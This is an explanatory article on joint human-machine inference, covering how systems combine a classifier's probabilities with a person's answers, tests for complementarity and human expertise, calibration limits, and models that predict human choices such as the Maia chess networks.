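# Joint human-machine inference: modelling what a person will conclude alongside the machine's own conclusion

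## Two inferences about one question

Joint human-machine inference is the study of systems that draw their own conclusion from data and also model what a person concludes about the same question. Most of these questions are classification problems, such as whether a patient has a disease or whether a forum message breaks the rules. A machine can answer with its own estimate alone, but a model of the person also lets the system work out when that person's answer is worth the time it takes and how much weight to give it.

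The idea dates from decision-support systems of the 1990s, which ran a model of the user alongside a model of the world. An early one was Vista, built for NASA engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines. Horvitz and Barry describe it in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (1995, posted online in 2013). In *The Lumière Project* (1998, posted online in 2013), Horvitz, Breese and colleagues summarize Vista's method as "concurrent inference with the user and expert models".

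### The quantities, and a scan

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses y for the true answer, x for the data the machine receives, z for anything only the person knows, and h for the person's answer. The machine uses x to compute a probability for every possible answer, written p(y|x), where the vertical bar means "given". This is the machine's own inference, made before anyone consults the person.

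In a simple example, a medical scan either shows disease (y = 1) or does not (y = 0), and the machine gives disease a probability of 0.30 from the image. A human reader examines the same scan and answers "disease" or "clear". In past cases, the reader answered "disease" on 80 per cent of scans that showed disease (a sensitivity of 0.80) and "clear" on 90 per cent of scans that did not (a specificity of 0.90). These three numbers are enough to calculate the probability of disease given both the machine's estimate and the reader's answer, provided that an assumption about how their errors relate holds (discussed below under conditional independence).

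The machine supplies a probability for every possible answer, while the reader supplies one word, such as "disease", which may reflect near certainty or a guess. People can state their confidence too, but *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) points out that doing so accurately is difficult and takes time. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022), people rated their confidence only as low, medium or high.

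Examples of z, what the person knows and the machine does not, are easy to find. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, by Rastogi, Liu and colleagues, gives the examples of a doctor who sees how ill a patient looks and a judge who talks with the defendant. *AI, Meet Human*, a survey of hybrid decision systems by Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), describes an online message that refers to an event outside the platform, which a moderator has heard about but the filter has no information on. If p(y|x) is exactly right, no one using x alone can be more accurate than someone who always picks its most probable answer. A person can do better only by knowing something more, as Nalisnick and colleagues explain.

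But real machines fall short of the ideal, so a person may add something even without private information. Steyvers and colleagues showed the same noisy photographs to people and to image classifiers, so the differences in their answers came from how they interpreted the pictures. On some pictures, all six human judges were right and highly confident, while at most one of the five classifiers was right. On others, at least four classifiers were right and at most one person was.

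### Predicting an answer, using it, and changing it

Researchers speak of "modelling the human" for three separate tasks, and a model that is good at one can be useless for another.

Predicting what a person will say means estimating p(h|x), the probability of each answer the person might give. This forecast is about the person and not directly about the disease, so a system might give a scan a high probability of disease and also predict, correctly, that the reader will call it clear, because the lesion is of a kind that readers miss. Since the machine computes the forecast from x, it contains nothing of z, and a machine that already makes full use of x learns nothing more about y by predicting the reader's answer. The forecast is useful for planning whether to ask, whom to ask and what to point out.

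Nalisnick and colleagues assume that nobody can model p(h|x) well, arguing that a good enough model could replace the person. That argument works for a person who has only x, but it is weaker for a reader who has met the patient, because even a perfect forecast from x averages over everything the reader might have learned from the meeting.

Once a person's answer h is known, the machine can use it to estimate p(y|x,h), the probability of the true answer y given the machine's data x and the person's answer. This depends on the reader's reliability, which is how often they say "disease" when disease is present and how often they say it when disease is absent. Reliability is different from predictability, since a reader who calls every scan clear is perfectly predictable but gives no information about whether disease is present.

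Predicting how a person will react to advice also requires a model of the decision they make after seeing the machine's output. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) treat that decision as a rule that combines the person's own information with the machine's signal, possibly badly. They split the effect of advice into the value the machine's information would have for someone who used it perfectly and a penalty for the way people actually use it. Advice does harm when the penalty exceeds that value. In their example, a physician does not realise that the machine's recommendation is already based on certain test results, and so counts them twice.

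In the scan example, the reader's rates of 0.80 and 0.90 therefore describe a reader working alone. If the reader sees the machine's 0.30 first, both rates may change. It would then be a mistake to put the reader's answer into a formula as an independent opinion, because the reader was responding to the machine's advice.

### Combining, delegating and advising

There are three basic ways to join a person and a machine, and they differ in who produces the final answer.

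In combination, the person and the machine both answer, and a formula merges their answers. In an example from Kerrigan and colleagues, a person looked at a distorted picture of a bear and said "dog", an image classifier gave "bear" a probability of 0.78, and the formula still returned "bear", at 0.74. Astronomers have searched for supernovae this way, merging volunteers' votes with a neural network's output. To use the person's answer well, the designers need to know how reliable the person is. The person also has to answer every case the formula merges, which takes up their time.

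In delegation, either the machine or the person decides each case alone. In moderation on large platforms, for example, a model often removes messages that plainly break the rules and passes doubtful ones to people. A component called the rejector chooses who decides. It has to choose before the person has answered and without access to z, so it must predict how likely the person is to be right on that particular case. Suppose that a machine classifies 90 per cent of sharp photographs correctly and 60 per cent of blurred ones, that a person classifies 75 per cent of both correctly, and that the two kinds are equally common. Each alone is right 75 per cent of the time. Sending the blurred photographs to the person and the sharp ones to the machine raises overall accuracy to 82.5 per cent.

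The remaining arrangement is advice, in which the machine makes a suggestion and the person decides. Radiologists who consult an image-analysis program work this way, as do people who talk a problem over with a chatbot. This is by far the most studied arrangement. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, collected 106 experiments, and in more than 95 per cent of the systems they covered, a person made the final decision after input from an algorithm. The person therefore has to combine the two conclusions mentally. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, point out that a disappointing result has two possible causes. Either the two parties had too little to offer each other, or they had enough and the person relied on the machine in the wrong cases. To tell these apart, they suggest comparing the advised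 person with a statistical combination of independent answers. If the statistical combination does well where the person did badly, the independent answers contained enough information for a better decision.

Punzi and colleagues divide systems differently, by how closely the person's steps are linked to the machine's. A person may oversee the machine and accept or reject its output, a router may assign each case to one of them, or the two may exchange corrections over many rounds. Oversight is a form of advice, and routing is delegation. Repeated exchange is harder to classify because each party's later answers depend on what the other has already said.

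### Why the better party sets the standard

The usual test of any arrangement is whether the person and machine together outperform the better of the two alone. This result is called complementarity, or synergy. The standard may seem harsh, and there are two easier alternatives.

One baseline for judging a human-machine team is the average accuracy of the two working alone. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, which Vaccaro and colleagues recount, the machine alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. The team beat the average of 64 but did worse than the machine alone. An organisation could always use the machine alone, so beating the average doesn't justify adding people. The same researchers ran a task on pictures of birds in which the machine scored 73 per cent, people 81, and the two together 90. Only the bird task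 shows complementarity, since the team did better than either the machine or the people alone.

The other easy standard is the unaided person. People with a more accurate machine can exceed it by copying the machine every time, but then, as Steyvers and Kumar remark, it is hard to say why they are involved at all. The standard is still useful where law or ethics requires a human decision. The machine cannot be used alone there, so the relevant measure is the improvement over unaided people, which Vaccaro and colleagues call augmentation. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, nonetheless treat complementarity as the purpose of building a team, since otherwise one could rely on people or machines alone.

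Because a second opinion often helps no matter who gives it, Steyvers and colleagues set a stricter test, requiring a human-machine pair to beat both a pair of humans and a pair of machines. How often systems pass depends heavily on how the person and machine are combined. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) describes synergy as well documented when statistical methods combine independent judgements, but poorly understood when people interact with a machine's output.

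### Four working terms

A machine's probabilities are calibrated if, among cases given probability p, a fraction p turn out true. If the machine assigns a 0.30 probability of disease to each of a hundred scans, about thirty of them should show disease. Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, and a correction fitted on past cases can remove much of the overconfidence. For the picture of the bear, the correction lowered the classifier's raw output from 0.86 to 0.78.

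Calibration is weaker than it sounds. If 5 per cent of all scans show disease, a machine that gives every scan 0.05 is calibrated but useless. Calibration also depends on how one groups the cases. Suppose that half of the hundred scans at 0.30 come from older patients, 25 of whom have the disease, and half from younger patients, 5 of whom do. The rate is 0.30 across the hundred, but 0.50 among the older patients and 0.10 among the younger. A reader who knows the patient's age has a z that separates these two groups, which the calibrated machine cannot tell apart.

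A confusion matrix describes the reliability of someone who gives answers without probabilities. For each true answer it lists how often the person gives each possible answer, p(h|y). For the reader of the scans it looks like this:

| True state of the scan | Reader answers "disease" | Reader answers "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| Shows disease | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Does not show disease | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Each row adds up to 1. The table grows quickly with more possible answers. Sixteen kinds of object need 256 entries, and filling them all from one person's record takes many cases. The table also averages over easy and hard scans. The reader may find every large lesion and miss most of the small ones, and the entry would still be 0.80.

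Conditional independence is the assumption that, given the true answer, the errors of person and machine are unrelated. Two competent judges will still often agree, because both respond to the truth. If we divide the scans that do show disease into those the machine scored high and those it scored low, conditional independence implies that the reader will detect the disease in 80 per cent of each group. If reader and machine both tend to miss faint lesions, the reader will detect it in a smaller share of the low-scoring group, and the assumption fails.

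The independence assumption usually fails to some degree. Kerrigan and colleagues adopt it for simplicity and concede that it is unlikely to hold exactly, though they found the remaining dependence fairly weak in their two sets of images. Steyvers and colleagues instead estimated the dependence. Given the true label, the underlying confidence of a person and a machine had a correlation of about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two machines. A machine's errors are therefore much less like a person's than another person's are, which is the statistical case for combining the two. But with a correlation of 0.4, a formula that assumes independence will still count part of the evidence twice.

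The likelihood ratio of an answer measures its strength as evidence. It is the probability of that answer if disease is present, divided by its probability if disease is absent. For this reader, the ratio is 0.80 divided by 0.10, or 8, when the answer is "disease", and 0.20 divided by 0.90, or about 0.22, when the answer is "clear". A ratio of 1 would mean the answer carries no information.

The likelihood ratio makes it easy to apply Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence. The new odds are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio. If a case starts at even odds, 1 to 1, and the reader says "disease", the odds rise to 8 to 1, a probability of about 0.89. If the reader says "clear", they fall to 0.22 to 1, or about 0.18. When the earlier odds come from the machine, this multiplication is valid only under conditional independence, because the reader's ratio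 has to be the same whatever the machine reported. This reader's "disease" is stronger evidence than a "clear", since it multiplies the odds by 8 while "clear" divides them by only 4.5.

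## Judging in advance whether a joint system can beat the better party

Designers can estimate what a joint system could gain before they build it, provided they have a record of the person and the machine answering the same questions separately, along with the true answers. Suppose the record covers 100 cases:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 70 | 10 |
| Person wrong | 15 | 5 |

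The person scores 80 and the machine 85. Someone who could always pick the right answer when either party had it would score 95, failing only on the 5 cases that both got wrong. Choosing between the two answers can therefore add at most 10 points to the machine's score.

Gaining any of those points depends on distinguishing the 10 cases where only the person is right from the 15 where only the machine is. A system that sides with the person on *a* of the 10 and *b* of the 15 scores 85 + *a* − *b*. Tossing a coin at every disagreement gives 82.5 on average, which is below the machine's own 85. Overriding the machine raises the score only if more than half of the overrides are correct. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for beating the machine when the machine is the more accurate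 party and the system always keeps an answer on which both agree.

Counts from seven clinical studies show that a joint system doesn't always beat the better party, even when the ceiling (the share of cases in which at least one party is right) is high. In one study, radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans before and after seeing the output of a simulated AI. Over 1,548 judgements, the radiologists' first answers were right 76 per cent of the time and the AI's 80 per cent, and the ceiling was 95 per cent. The radiologists' final answers were right only 77 per cent of the time. They had kept their own answer against the AI's 440 times, and were right in 202 of those cases (46 per cent). In a study of colorectal lesions, the ceiling was lower, at 87 per cent, and the endoscopists' first answers were right 77 per cent of the time and the AI's 73 per cent. But when the endoscopists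 kept their own answer against the AI's, they were right in 79 per cent of cases, and their final answers were right 80 per cent of the time.

The ceiling also includes luck. On yes-or-no questions, a person who answers by tossing a coin will be right on about half of the machine's 15 errors. This raises the ceiling from 85 to 92.5, though nobody could know which of the person's answers to trust.

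### The marginal value of a second opinion

A better measure counts only what someone could achieve with the evidence available at the time. Amin and colleagues define the marginal value of the machine's information as the best achievable loss without it minus the best achievable loss with it. Loss is the cost of a decision given the truth, such as 1 for every wrong answer. If H is the person's information and A the machine's, then

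v(A | H) = (lowest expected loss using H) − (lowest expected loss using H and A).

This value is never negative, because the decision-maker can ignore A. It is also an upper limit on what a real person would gain. Swapping A and H gives the value the person adds to the machine.

A more accurate machine can have a lower marginal value than a weaker one. Suppose a quantity is the sum of ten independent numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the loss is the squared error of a forecast. The best forecast adds up the known numbers, and its expected loss equals the count of unknown ones. A person who knows the first six has an expected loss of 4. A machine that knows the first seven has a loss of 3, and a machine that knows the last four has a loss of 6. Adding the more accurate machine reduces the person's loss from 4 to 3, which is no better than that machine alone, while adding the weaker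 machine reduces it to 0 because the two together know all ten numbers.

Information that has no value alone can even become valuable when combined with other information. Amin and colleagues give the example of a rare disease that doctors treat only when its probability is high enough. Suppose that 1 per cent of patients have the disease, that the treatment threshold is 0.5, and that a positive finding from either the doctor or the machine has a likelihood ratio of 20. One positive finding raises the probability to about 0.17, so the doctor does not treat. Two positive findings raise it to about 0.80, if their errors are independent given whether the patient has the disease, and the doctor treats.

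Nobody can observe everything a person knows, but Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, estimate a similar quantity from the person's recorded decisions. They fit one model that predicts the truth from those decisions alone, and another that also uses the machine's output. For each case they find the best decision under each model, then average the difference in payoff. The method treats the models' probabilities as correct, so the models need to be tested on new cases and checked for calibration. The estimate may overstate what the machine adds, because the person may have had the same information but been unable to express it in a one-word answer. In an experiment with online participants, Guo and colleagues found that a model with more complementary information by this measure improved people's decisions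 more.

### Where useful differences come from

Even without a record, designers can ask why the person and the machine would differ. Rastogi and colleagues compare the two by how each defines the task, what information it receives, how it processes that information and what it produces.

Having different information is the most obvious way for two parties to do better together than the better one does alone, and it also affects how best to combine their predictions. Rastogi and colleagues simulated a person and a machine who each saw some of ten features, and varied how many features they shared. The best joint answer tended to blend both predictions on each case when they shared few features, and more often used only one party's prediction when they shared most, which is closer to delegation.

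Two parties with the same information can still make different kinds of error. People reason about causes, which helps them with unusual cases but also leads them to see causes that aren't there. Machines are better at detecting small numerical differences and patterns spread over large data sets.

Differences in goals are harder to handle because they can make the table misleading. Rastogi and colleagues cite a hospital tool that used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for their need, and so contributed to worse provision for Black patients than for white ones. If the "true answer" in the record is cost, a clinician who judges need correctly may appear to be wrong. Likewise, a lender may reject the machine's advice in order to preserve a relationship with a client, and this would look like an error in a record of defaults.

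People may also answer the same case differently on another day, while a standard model gives the same output every time. A consistent machine can help them, but it can't learn anything from disagreements caused by their inconsistency. Rastogi and colleagues complain that many experiments offer little reason to expect complementary strengths, for example because they give untrained online workers a task that requires expertise.

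### Testing whether people know more than the record

A person may be less accurate than a machine and still know something that no algorithm could learn from the recorded data. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) offers a test for this. The null hypothesis is that the person's answer h is independent of the truth y given the recorded data x. The conditional independence described earlier is instead conditional on y. If the null hypothesis holds, adding h cannot improve on the best possible prediction of y from x.

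The test has three steps:

1. Pair up cases whose recorded data are identical, or as similar as possible.
2. For each pair, swap the person's two answers with probability one half, then count the errors in the resulting data set.
3. Repeat this many times, and find how often the shuffled answers do at least as well as the real ones. That share is, in effect, the p-value.

Alur and colleagues applied it to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors can assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a scale from 0 to 23 based on nine items such as pulse and haemoglobin. The researchers counted hospital admission as a prediction of an adverse outcome, meaning urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of an initial discharge.

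The physicians look replaceable if accuracy is the only measure. They admitted 86 per cent of patients, though only about 42 per cent had an adverse outcome, and 55 per cent of their decisions were right. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60 per cent of the time and caught 98 per cent of the serious cases, compared with the physicians' 99 per cent. A threshold of 7 raises accuracy to 79 per cent but misses 27 per cent of the serious cases.

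The test nevertheless found strong evidence that the physicians had information beyond the nine items. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical items, swapping the two decisions within a pair changed the number of errors in only 44 pairs, those where the patients had different outcomes and the physicians had admitted just one of them. In 42 of the 44, they had admitted the patient who went on to have the adverse outcome, compared with about 22 expected if they had no extra information (p < 0.001). With only 100 pairs, the split was 5 to 1 (p = 0.061), so a negative result from a small record is only weak evidence that the physicians had no extra information.

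The result applies only to those nine items. A better data set might include others, such as blood-thinning drugs, which the score leaves out but a physician can ask about. The result also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome. Admission might make urgent treatment more likely, although a different specialist usually decided on treatment at these hospitals, which reduces the problem. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, whose actions are supposed to change what happens to students. In that setting, a link between action and outcome that the recorded data don't explain is necessary to show that advisers target students expertly, but it isn't sufficient.

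### Cases that no algorithm can tell apart

Exact matches soon run out. Even with nine simple items, 2,893 of the bleeding patients fell into 669 groups, most with only a handful of members, and two X-rays are never identical. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore group cases that look the same to every algorithm in a chosen class F, which might contain eight particular neural networks or all small decision trees. A set of cases S is α-indistinguishable if, for every algorithm f in F,

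|Cov(f(x), y | x in S)| ≤ α.

Within S, the predictions of every algorithm in the class have little or no covariance with the truth. The method divides all cases into such sets and, in each one, fits a simple regression that predicts y from the person's answer h. Alur and colleagues prove that the regression's mean squared error in a set is at most that of any f in F, minus 4 Cov(y, h)², plus 2α. The more strongly the person's answers covary with the truth within a set, the larger the guaranteed gain, and where the covariance is zero, the regression gives the person's answer no weight.

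One test of the idea used 500 chest X-rays, which eight leading algorithms and three radiologists checked for a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms performed about equally well. But on 148 of the X-rays (29.6 per cent), all eight algorithms reported a collapse, so they could not separate the true cases from the false alarms. The radiologists could, to some extent. Within this group, one radiologist correctly cleared 42.9 per cent of the patients without a collapse while detecting 84.0 per cent of those with one.

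How much this is worth depends on how much harm a missed collapsed lung does compared with a false alarm. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung. They also imply that the algorithms read 106 of the X-rays correctly, and the three radiologists 107, 97 and 107. Handing these X-rays over would hardly change the number of correct answers, though it could help if false alarms were especially harmful. The answers were judged against the majority vote of five other radiologists, so some of the advantage may come from shared habits of reading X-rays.

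*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on the bleeding patients, again found that physicians' decisions could contain information yet bring little or no gain in accuracy. The researchers sorted the patients into seven groups that small decision trees could not usefully divide further, and the physicians' decisions still carried information within those groups. But adding those decisions to the predictions lowered the mean squared error only from 0.1442 to 0.1362 on 724 new patients, a difference that was not statistically significant. Consulting physicians in only one of the seven groups and automating the rest cut the false positive rate from 77.0 to 53.6 per cent. It also lowered the share of serious cases caught from 99.7 to 97.4 per cent, below the 99 per cent that clinical guidelines expect.

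### Why calibration is not enough

One might hope to avoid collecting a joint record by making sure that each party is calibrated and then using a sensible rule, such as averaging their probabilities. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that no such rule is safe. Their theorem covers yes-or-no questions on which two or more parties give calibrated probabilities. A fixed, deterministic rule turns those probabilities into a yes or a no, and the measure of success is the share of correct answers. They call a rule reliable if, in every possible setting, it is at least as accurate as the *least* accurate party. The theorem states that any reliable rule must always follow the same party, except where some party gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. (When the chosen party's probability is exactly one half, the rule must always give the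 same answer.)

The proof takes any rule that sometimes contradicts each party and constructs a setting in which those contradictions are mistakes. For averaging, 34 cases are enough:

| Number of cases | Truth | Person's probability of disease | Machine's probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Clear | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | Disease | 0.4 | 1 |
| 12 | Disease | 1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | Clear | 0.8 | 0.4 |
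| 2 | Disease | 1 | 0.4 |
| 12 | Disease | 0.8 | 1 |

Both parties are calibrated. For example, the person says 0.4 on five cases, and two of them show disease. The person and the machine are each right on 29 cases when their own probabilities are rounded to a yes or a no. The average is above one half in every row, so the averaging rule always gives "disease" and is right on only 28. Following whichever party is more confident gives the same result.

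A joint record of these cases would show that a 0.4 from one party alongside a 0.8 from the other always means "clear", and a rule that used this fact would get all 34 right. Calibration measures how often the person is right when they give 0.4, but not how often they are right when they give 0.4 *and* the machine gives 0.8. To learn that, designers need past cases that include both parties' answers and the outcome. Otherwise, they have to assume that the parties' errors are independent, which they can rarely guarantee for a person and a machine.

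The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't imply that averaging usually fails. It also assumes that performance is measured by counting correct answers. Peng and colleagues note that under squared error, the average is never worse than the worst party. They leave open the case of questions with more than two answers.

Joint records are often hard to collect because someone has to find out the truth. A scientist can collect a language model's forecasts for a thousand experiments in an afternoon, but running the experiments takes far longer. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study a forecaster who knows how the machine's forecasts relate to their own but not how closely the machine's forecasts follow the truth. In their basic model, errors are normally distributed and the loss is squared error. If the forecaster knew both relationships, any information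 in the machine's forecasts that was not already in their own would help. Without that knowledge, they can still guarantee an improvement if the machine's covariance with the truth exceeds some positive minimum δ and its errors are not positively correlated with their own.

A guarantee is harder to obtain when the two parties' errors are positively correlated. The largest possible covariance between their errors must then be less than δ multiplied by the share of the variance in the person's forecasts that is due to error. If that share is one half, this covariance must stay below half of δ. When errors are more strongly shared, the guarantee therefore requires a better machine or a worse person. Steyvers and colleagues derive a related condition for when accuracy and correlation are known, which appears below with their method of combination. On benchmarks from forecasting and social science,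 Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated. Telling the models to concentrate on what others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

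## Building a model that predicts the person's answer

A person model can be as small as a table of four numbers or as large as a language model with 70 billion parameters. The choice depends mostly on how many recorded answers the designers have and whether those answers come from the people the system will work with. If they have none, designers can ask expert trainers to describe how users reason (discussed below under choosing what to show).

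### Counting past answers

Estimating a confusion matrix takes little data and almost no computing. The designers take cases whose true answer they know. For each true answer, they count how often the person gave each response and divide by the number of cases with that true answer. If the reader in the scan example answered "disease" on 16 of 20 diseased scans, the estimated sensitivity is 0.80. With only 20 scans, this estimate is very uncertain, and its 95 per cent Wilson interval runs from about 0.58 to 0.92.

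Uncertainty about the smaller entries matters even more. Suppose the reader also cleared 18 of 20 healthy scans. The estimated specificity is 0.90, with an interval from 0.70 to 0.97, so the false alarm rate could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.30. Even if the sensitivity is exactly 0.80, the likelihood ratio of the answer "disease" could be anywhere from about 2.7 to 29, and a case that starts at even odds would end at a probability between 0.73 and 0.97. Estimating the sensitivity to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 diseased scans. If 5 per cent of scans show disease, the reader would have to assess about 5,000 scans to see that many.

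Small counts also produce zeros. If the reader caught all 20 diseased scans, the table would give "clear" a probability of 0 when disease is present, and Bayes' rule would then give disease a probability of 0 whenever the reader answered "clear". The usual remedy is smoothing, or adding a small number to every cell before dividing. Adding 1 turns 16 out of 20 into 17 out of 22, or 0.77. With sixteen possible answers, adding 1 to each would give 17 out of 36, or 0.47, which is far too low, so designers with many categories add a fraction instead.

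Pooling fills the gaps with other people's answers. Suppose the reader's colleagues detect 70 per cent of diseased scans on average. The designers can treat this as 10 imaginary scans, 7 of them detected, and add them to the reader's own record:

(16 + 7) / (20 + 10) = 0.77.

A reader with no record starts at 0.70, while one who has detected 160 of 200 gets 0.795, so the colleagues' influence fades as the record grows. The right number of imaginary scans depends on how much readers differ, and it should be large if they are nearly alike. A hierarchical model, which fits everyone's records together, can estimate this number.

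Kerrigan and colleagues found that as few as ten labelled examples were enough to fit their method of combining a person's answer with a classifier's. This is compatible with the wide intervals above, because a rough table can still lead to the right answer in most cases. A rough table is less useful to someone who needs to know whether the probability is 0.73 or 0.97.

The same table gives a forecast of what the reader will say. If the machine gives a scan a 0.30 probability of disease, and the reader's answer depends only on whether disease is present, the probability that the reader will answer "disease" is

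0.80 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.31.

This forecast stays between 0.10 and 0.80, whatever the machine's confidence. It also can't identify a faint lesion that the reader will probably miss.

### Modelling how the person decides

A cognitive model does allow for differences between cases, without needing many more answers. It is a small set of equations for how someone turns evidence into an answer, with a few parameters to fit. For a yes-or-no judgement, the standard choice is signal detection theory. It assumes that each scan gives the reader an impression whose strength includes random noise, and that the reader answers "disease" whenever that strength passes a threshold. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and clear scans have an average strength of 0, then a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 imply an average strength of 2.12 for diseased scans and a threshold of 1.28.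 The model can then extrapolate to a lesion that makes half the usual impression, predicting that the reader will detect the disease only 41 per cent of the time. Predicting the reader's confidence requires more thresholds, as in the ordered-probit model described below with methods of combination.

Other equations cover people who learn as they go. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) use the Rescorla-Wagner model for a task in which someone chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. The person keeps an estimate V of what each machine is worth, and after receiving a reward r updates the estimate for the chosen machine:

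V ← V + α(r − V).

The learning rate α sets how far one result shifts the person's estimate V for a machine. The probability of choosing a machine is proportional to exp(βV), so a higher β makes the choice less random. If the estimates for two machines are 0.8 and 0.2, a person with β = 0 chooses at random, one with β = 2.5 picks the machine with the higher estimate 82 per cent of the time, and one with β = 10 almost always picks it.

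Cognitive models typically fail because their equations are wrong, and more data won't fix that. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) describes a neural network that researchers trained in 2021 on people's choices in about 13,000 gambling problems. The network captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed.

### Networks trained on people's answers

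With enough recorded answers, designers can skip the equations and train an ordinary classifier, using the person's answer as the label instead of the true answer. The classifier estimates p(h|x) directly. The true answers aren't needed, so the data can be much cheaper to collect than data for a confusion matrix. But the classifier needs many answers, especially wrong ones. If people are right 95 per cent of the time, a thousand answers contain only about fifty errors.

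Online chess has supplied millions of examples of the moves people choose. The Maia models predict which move a person will play, given the position and the player's rating, which runs from roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest. The original Maia (2020) was a set of nine networks, each for a different band of ratings. Networks trained separately can give inconsistent predictions from one skill level to the next (*Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games*, 2025). Maia-2 (2024) replaced the nine networks with a single one that takes both players' ratings as inputs.

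Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduced its successor, Maia-3, in *Chessformer*. They trained it on fast games played on the site Lichess between January 2023 and July 2025, resampled so that every skill level counted equally. They tested it on 884,049 positions from 2022. These excluded the first ten moves of each game, which are easy to memorise, and any position reached after a player had dropped below 30 seconds on the clock.

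| Model | Human moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Maia (network nearest the player's rating) | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| Allie, which reads the game as a sequence of moves | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

A player has more than 30 legal moves to choose from on average, so these are strong predictions. Maia and Maia-2 take only the current position as input. Maia-3 also takes the seven positions before it. Monroe and colleagues found that this history improved its predictions substantially, but that extending the history to 31 positions did not improve them significantly further. History presumably helps because a player's recent moves partly reflect their plan.

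A network like this can fail in situations that its training data didn't cover. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) used Maia as a stand-in for the human half of a team with Leela, a much stronger chess engine. Playing with Leela took games into positions that ordinary players might not reach. Maia's moves still showed most of the human biases examined. One exception was the human reluctance to move pieces backwards, since Maia avoided such moves no more than Leela did.

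A correct forecast of a mistake also doesn't show what the person failed to notice. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at low ratings and the best move at high ones. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from Maia-2's internal states. These classifiers were about 96 per cent accurate at every rating. Retraining only Maia-2's final layer raised the share of best moves at ratings below 1200 from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent, although Maia-2 could already solve all these positions at its highest setting. Maia-2 can therefore predict that a beginner will overlook a threat while representing that threat internally. A chess tutor could use its forecast of the move, but not its internal states, as a guide to what the beginner had seen.

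### From a group to one person

Maia models a typical player at a given rating, but two players with the same rating may make quite different mistakes. According to earlier work that *Matilda* (2026) summarises, training a separate copy of Maia on one person's games improves its predictions by 4 to 5 percentage points but takes at least 5,000 games. With about 1,000 games, the general model is often better.

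A model of one person needs less data if it starts from similar people. Maia4All, the method in *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), first learns a set of prototype chess players with long records, then describes a newcomer by their resemblance to them. It can begin predicting the newcomer's moves from about 20 games. When data were scarce, training Maia-2 further without the prototypes gained only half a percentage point.

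Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *L2CU*, apply a similar idea to classification. Their method, whose name stands for "learning to complement unseen users", works as follows:

1. For each past user, take 20 answers from every category and group the users whose answers follow similar patterns. The number of groups, or profiles, comes from a standard measure of how well separated they are.
2. Estimate a confusion matrix for each profile, and draw extra artificial answers from it.
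3. For each profile, train a network that takes both the image and a user's answer and predicts the right label. If the truth is unknown, a consensus of the users' labels replaces it.
4. Ask a new user to label a small set of images with known answers (200 for ten categories), and assign them to the closest profile.
5. Pair the user with that profile's network only if the machine alone was more accurate than the user on those images.

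The results look excellent:

| Images | New users | User alone | User with L2CU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10N) | 80 | 83.6% | 98.9% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10H) | 2,022 | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST-H) | 182 | 66.2% | 87.8% |
| Tissue samples (Chaoyang) | 2 | 85.8% | 98.8% |

Comparing the method with the user alone overstates its benefit, because step 5 leaves out users who beat the machine. On CIFAR-10H, the machine alone was right 97.1 per cent of the time, so the method's gain was about 2 points over the machine, compared with about 5 over the user.

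A more serious problem is that Pitawela and colleagues simulated the test answers. They estimated a confusion matrix for each new user and drew the user's answers from it at random. A simulated user is no more likely to mislabel a blurred horse than a sharp one, so conditional independence holds by construction. Real people and classifiers tend to fail on some of the same pictures, so the gains with real answers would probably be smaller.

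It is also unclear how distinct the profiles are. The separation score, which can reach 1, was only 0.01 for both sets of everyday objects. Yet using one profile instead of two lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10N from 98.9 to 91.8 per cent, a surprisingly large loss if the two groups are so alike.

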